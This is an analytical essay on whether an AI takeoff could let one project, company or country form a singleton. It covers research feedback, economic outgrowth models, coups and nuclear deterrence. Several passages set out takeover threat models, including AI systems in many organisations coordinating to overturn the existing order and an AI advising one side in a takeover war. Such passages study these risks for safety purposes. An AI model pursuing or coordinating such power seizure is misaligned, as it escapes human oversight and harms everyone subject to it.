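Eight points would double researchers' output, according to the poll of Anthropic staff behind the estimate of AI's feedback loop. That would be a useful advantage but far from enough for domination, and the poll probably overstates the gain.

Public rankings could fail to show a lead that matters. A lab can keep its best model for its own research, and Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only if its unreleased models are included. If labs start to hold back more of their best work, as they would if they thought a takeoff was near, the time between public releases will be a weaker guide to who is ahead.

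### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Whether one project can get far ahead of the others depends partly on where progress comes from. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky. By Grace's account, Hanson thought they disagreed about whether AI has important "architectural" innovations still to come, which she takes to mean innovations with large effects. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He thought "getting lots of detail right" mattered far more.

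If Hanson is right, no project can find most of the details by itself. Different projects will find different ones, and a project that trades or publishes its improvements will usually learn more than a project that hides them. He therefore has reason to expect many competing projects at similar levels.

The earlier cases mostly support him on the number of improvements. Recent speedrun records and most improvements to transformers brought only modest gains. But the transformer itself and the n-gram method in the speedrun brought large ones. Neither gave its inventors a lasting monopoly, because they published it. A large innovation would produce a lasting lead only if its inventors kept it secret while they used it.

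The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote a guest section in Grace's post, thinks that a small group will fall behind even with better technology, because the rest of the world does so much more research. He calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A 1,000-fold increase would make it equivalent to a trillion-dollar project, which is still less than the world spends on its armed forces. Christiano thinks that such a jump is conceivable but unlikely, and that the team would usually do better to sell its technology.

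The figure depends on the project's budget. One that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same size. One of Grace's readers objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can defeat the world's armies, or steal faster than others produce. Christiano replied that a government is more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm is to rob the world without serious consequences.

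He accepted one exception. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% of them. The change would have to surprise investors, who would otherwise have bid up the price of AI research in advance.

### A large jump that soon slows

A singleton could still form if the return to research, *r*, is below 1. Progress may go through a burst before it slows in percentage terms. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. A rival starts six months later and improves in the same way.

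| Months since the leader started | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| 12 | 46 | 14 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 101 | 46 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 182 | 101 | 1.8 |

The leader's advantage in software efficiency is greatest when the follower starts, and most of it disappears within six months. During that time, the leader could run many times as many AI workers on the same chips. To become a singleton, it would have to use those workers to gain a lasting advantage, such as by controlling the chip supply or damaging its rivals' projects.

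A burst like this is also more dangerous if only one project has it. If the burst depends on an idea that rivals can copy in weeks, every project has one at nearly the same time.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also gain a decisive advantage by growing its economy faster than everyone else. Forethought argues that once AI and robots can do most work, an economy can spend its output on building more of them, so that its growth keeps speeding up. This could happen even if intelligence proved very hard to improve, because the machines don't have to become more intelligent.

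In Forethought's model, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. Suppose two blocs have 60% and 40% of world output, do not trade, and each have a percentage growth rate proportional to their size. When the larger bloc has grown tenfold, it has 86% of world output, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

The United States has about a quarter of world output today. In this model, it could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely with one another, because together they would be the larger economy. But it could pass 50% if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

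Forethought's strongest objection to its own argument is that technology spreads. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. AI systems would, for example, teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. The leading country could stop this only by blocking sales that its own companies would profit from. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, coordinated effort. It thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips.

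A bloc that tried this would also set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and that a single country would not have the problem because its government could prevent a split.

A company would find it much harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that one company has a monopoly on frontier AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest after nine months, with $512 trillion. Forethought at first expected capital to double about once a year after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years even if the rest of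 the world did not grow, and it would be unlikely to keep its monopoly that long. A later note in the article says that faster doubling is more plausible if software improves explosively first. The company's prospects therefore depend more on recalcitrance than a country's do.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would stay ahead even after others matched its technology. But if countries can claim territory in space only in proportion to the size of their economies, expansion would preserve an existing advantage without increasing it. Forethought leaves open which is more likely.

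### Taking power from inside

Every route described so far involves defeating outsiders. Kokotajlo thinks a small group is more likely to gain control of a larger one from within, which has happened often in history. A company that could not defeat the American government in a war might take it over by using AI to make its lobbying and activism far more effective. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

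Grace's readers discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent for an AI takeover, because a few hundred men won each of them. Others objected that the Spanish brought diseases to which they were immune, and that many local rebels fought on their side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between groups of people in which the AI advised one side. The conquests are good evidence that a small force can exploit existing divisions, but we can't use them to estimate how large a technological lead it needs, because nobody can separate the effect of Spanish weapons from that of smallpox.

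High recalcitrance offers little protection against a coup. The conspirators need an advantage only over their own government, which may be using much weaker AI than the leading labs. But a successful coup would give them one country, and they would still have to deal with the others to form a singleton. Forethought argues that a coup would make it easier for a country to outgrow the rest, because a group that controlled the state through obedient AI could block foreign sales that a democracy would probably allow.

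Large numbers of AI workers could also provide power without further gains in intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that each year the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. The number of AI workers could therefore grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Even if recalcitrance rose so sharply that efficiency stopped improving, new chips alone would multiply the number of AI workers about 16-fold in three years.

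However, a large workforce may not act as a single agent. Grace points out that AI systems could together be more capable than all of humanity without any of them gaining a strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies. A company might supply the AI used in every office and still have little control over the world.

This would change if the copies had goals of their own. Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems in many organisations joining together to overturn the old order, as in a revolution. Then no project would need a lead, and rivalry between companies would not prevent the takeover. Bostrom's 2005 note allows for this kind of singleton, because it counts agents that come to share the same basic values as a single agency. The likelihood of such a singleton depends much more on what goals the systems have and how easily they can communicate than on recalcitrance.

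### Deterrence

An AI project that wants to dominate the world must also deal with states that have nuclear weapons. The essay Situational Awareness claims that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Grace's readers disagreed about whether it could have. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its industry, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

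A rival that already has nuclear weapons is harder to dominate. Suppose it has 200 warheads and the leader has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 87%. If the leader's chance of stopping each warhead rises to 99.9%, the chance that at least one gets through is still 18%, and it falls to 2% only at 99.99%. A leader could therefore be a hundred times as capable as its rival by some measures and still be unwilling to attack. It would need to find or disable nearly every weapon, perhaps by breaking into the systems that control them.

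Deterrence also gives a rival a reason to act early, because a state that expects to lose its independence may prefer to sabotage the leader's data centres while it still can. The leader has to take this into account. Forethought sets military responses aside in its argument about growth, which is a serious omission, since a country that outgrew the world over several years would give others plenty of warning. Rising recalcitrance slows the takeoff and gives rivals more time to notice and respond, so it strengthens deterrence as well as shrinking the lead.

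### Agreement among states

States could also form a singleton by agreement, without any takeoff. According to Bostrom's 2005 note, even a moral code could qualify if it spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, mainly because of the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. His prediction therefore does not depend on AI being easy to improve.

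He expected support to grow if problems such as arms races became more obvious, and to grow faster after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, but neither could overrule its strongest members. The clearest attempt to put a dangerous technology under joint control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. The United States proposed to give control of nuclear technology to an international body. The Soviet Union refused, according to one of Grace's readers, because the communist countries could be outvoted at the United Nations. A state that expected to be outvoted would have the same reason to refuse an AI treaty.

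*AI 2040*, a proposal by Kokotajlo and many co-authors that he discussed with Lawfare, is less ambitious. The United States and China would be very open with each other about their AI research, so that neither would feel it had to race. This would delay superintelligence without creating a world government. The arrangement would be a singleton only if the two countries later set up a body that could enforce the rules on them and everyone else.

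Whether states could enforce such rules depends on what improving AI requires. A state that leaves a shared nuclear programme must build reactors and obtain fissile material, but one that leaves a shared AI project might need only to copy some files. If further progress takes enormous compute, the copied files are of limited use without large data centres, which inspectors can find. If a few insights are enough, a small team could continue in secret, and Bostrom warns that governments would struggle to trace a project designed to be secret from the start. An agreement would be hardest to enforce if recalcitrance were low, which is also when a single project has the best chance of winning control.
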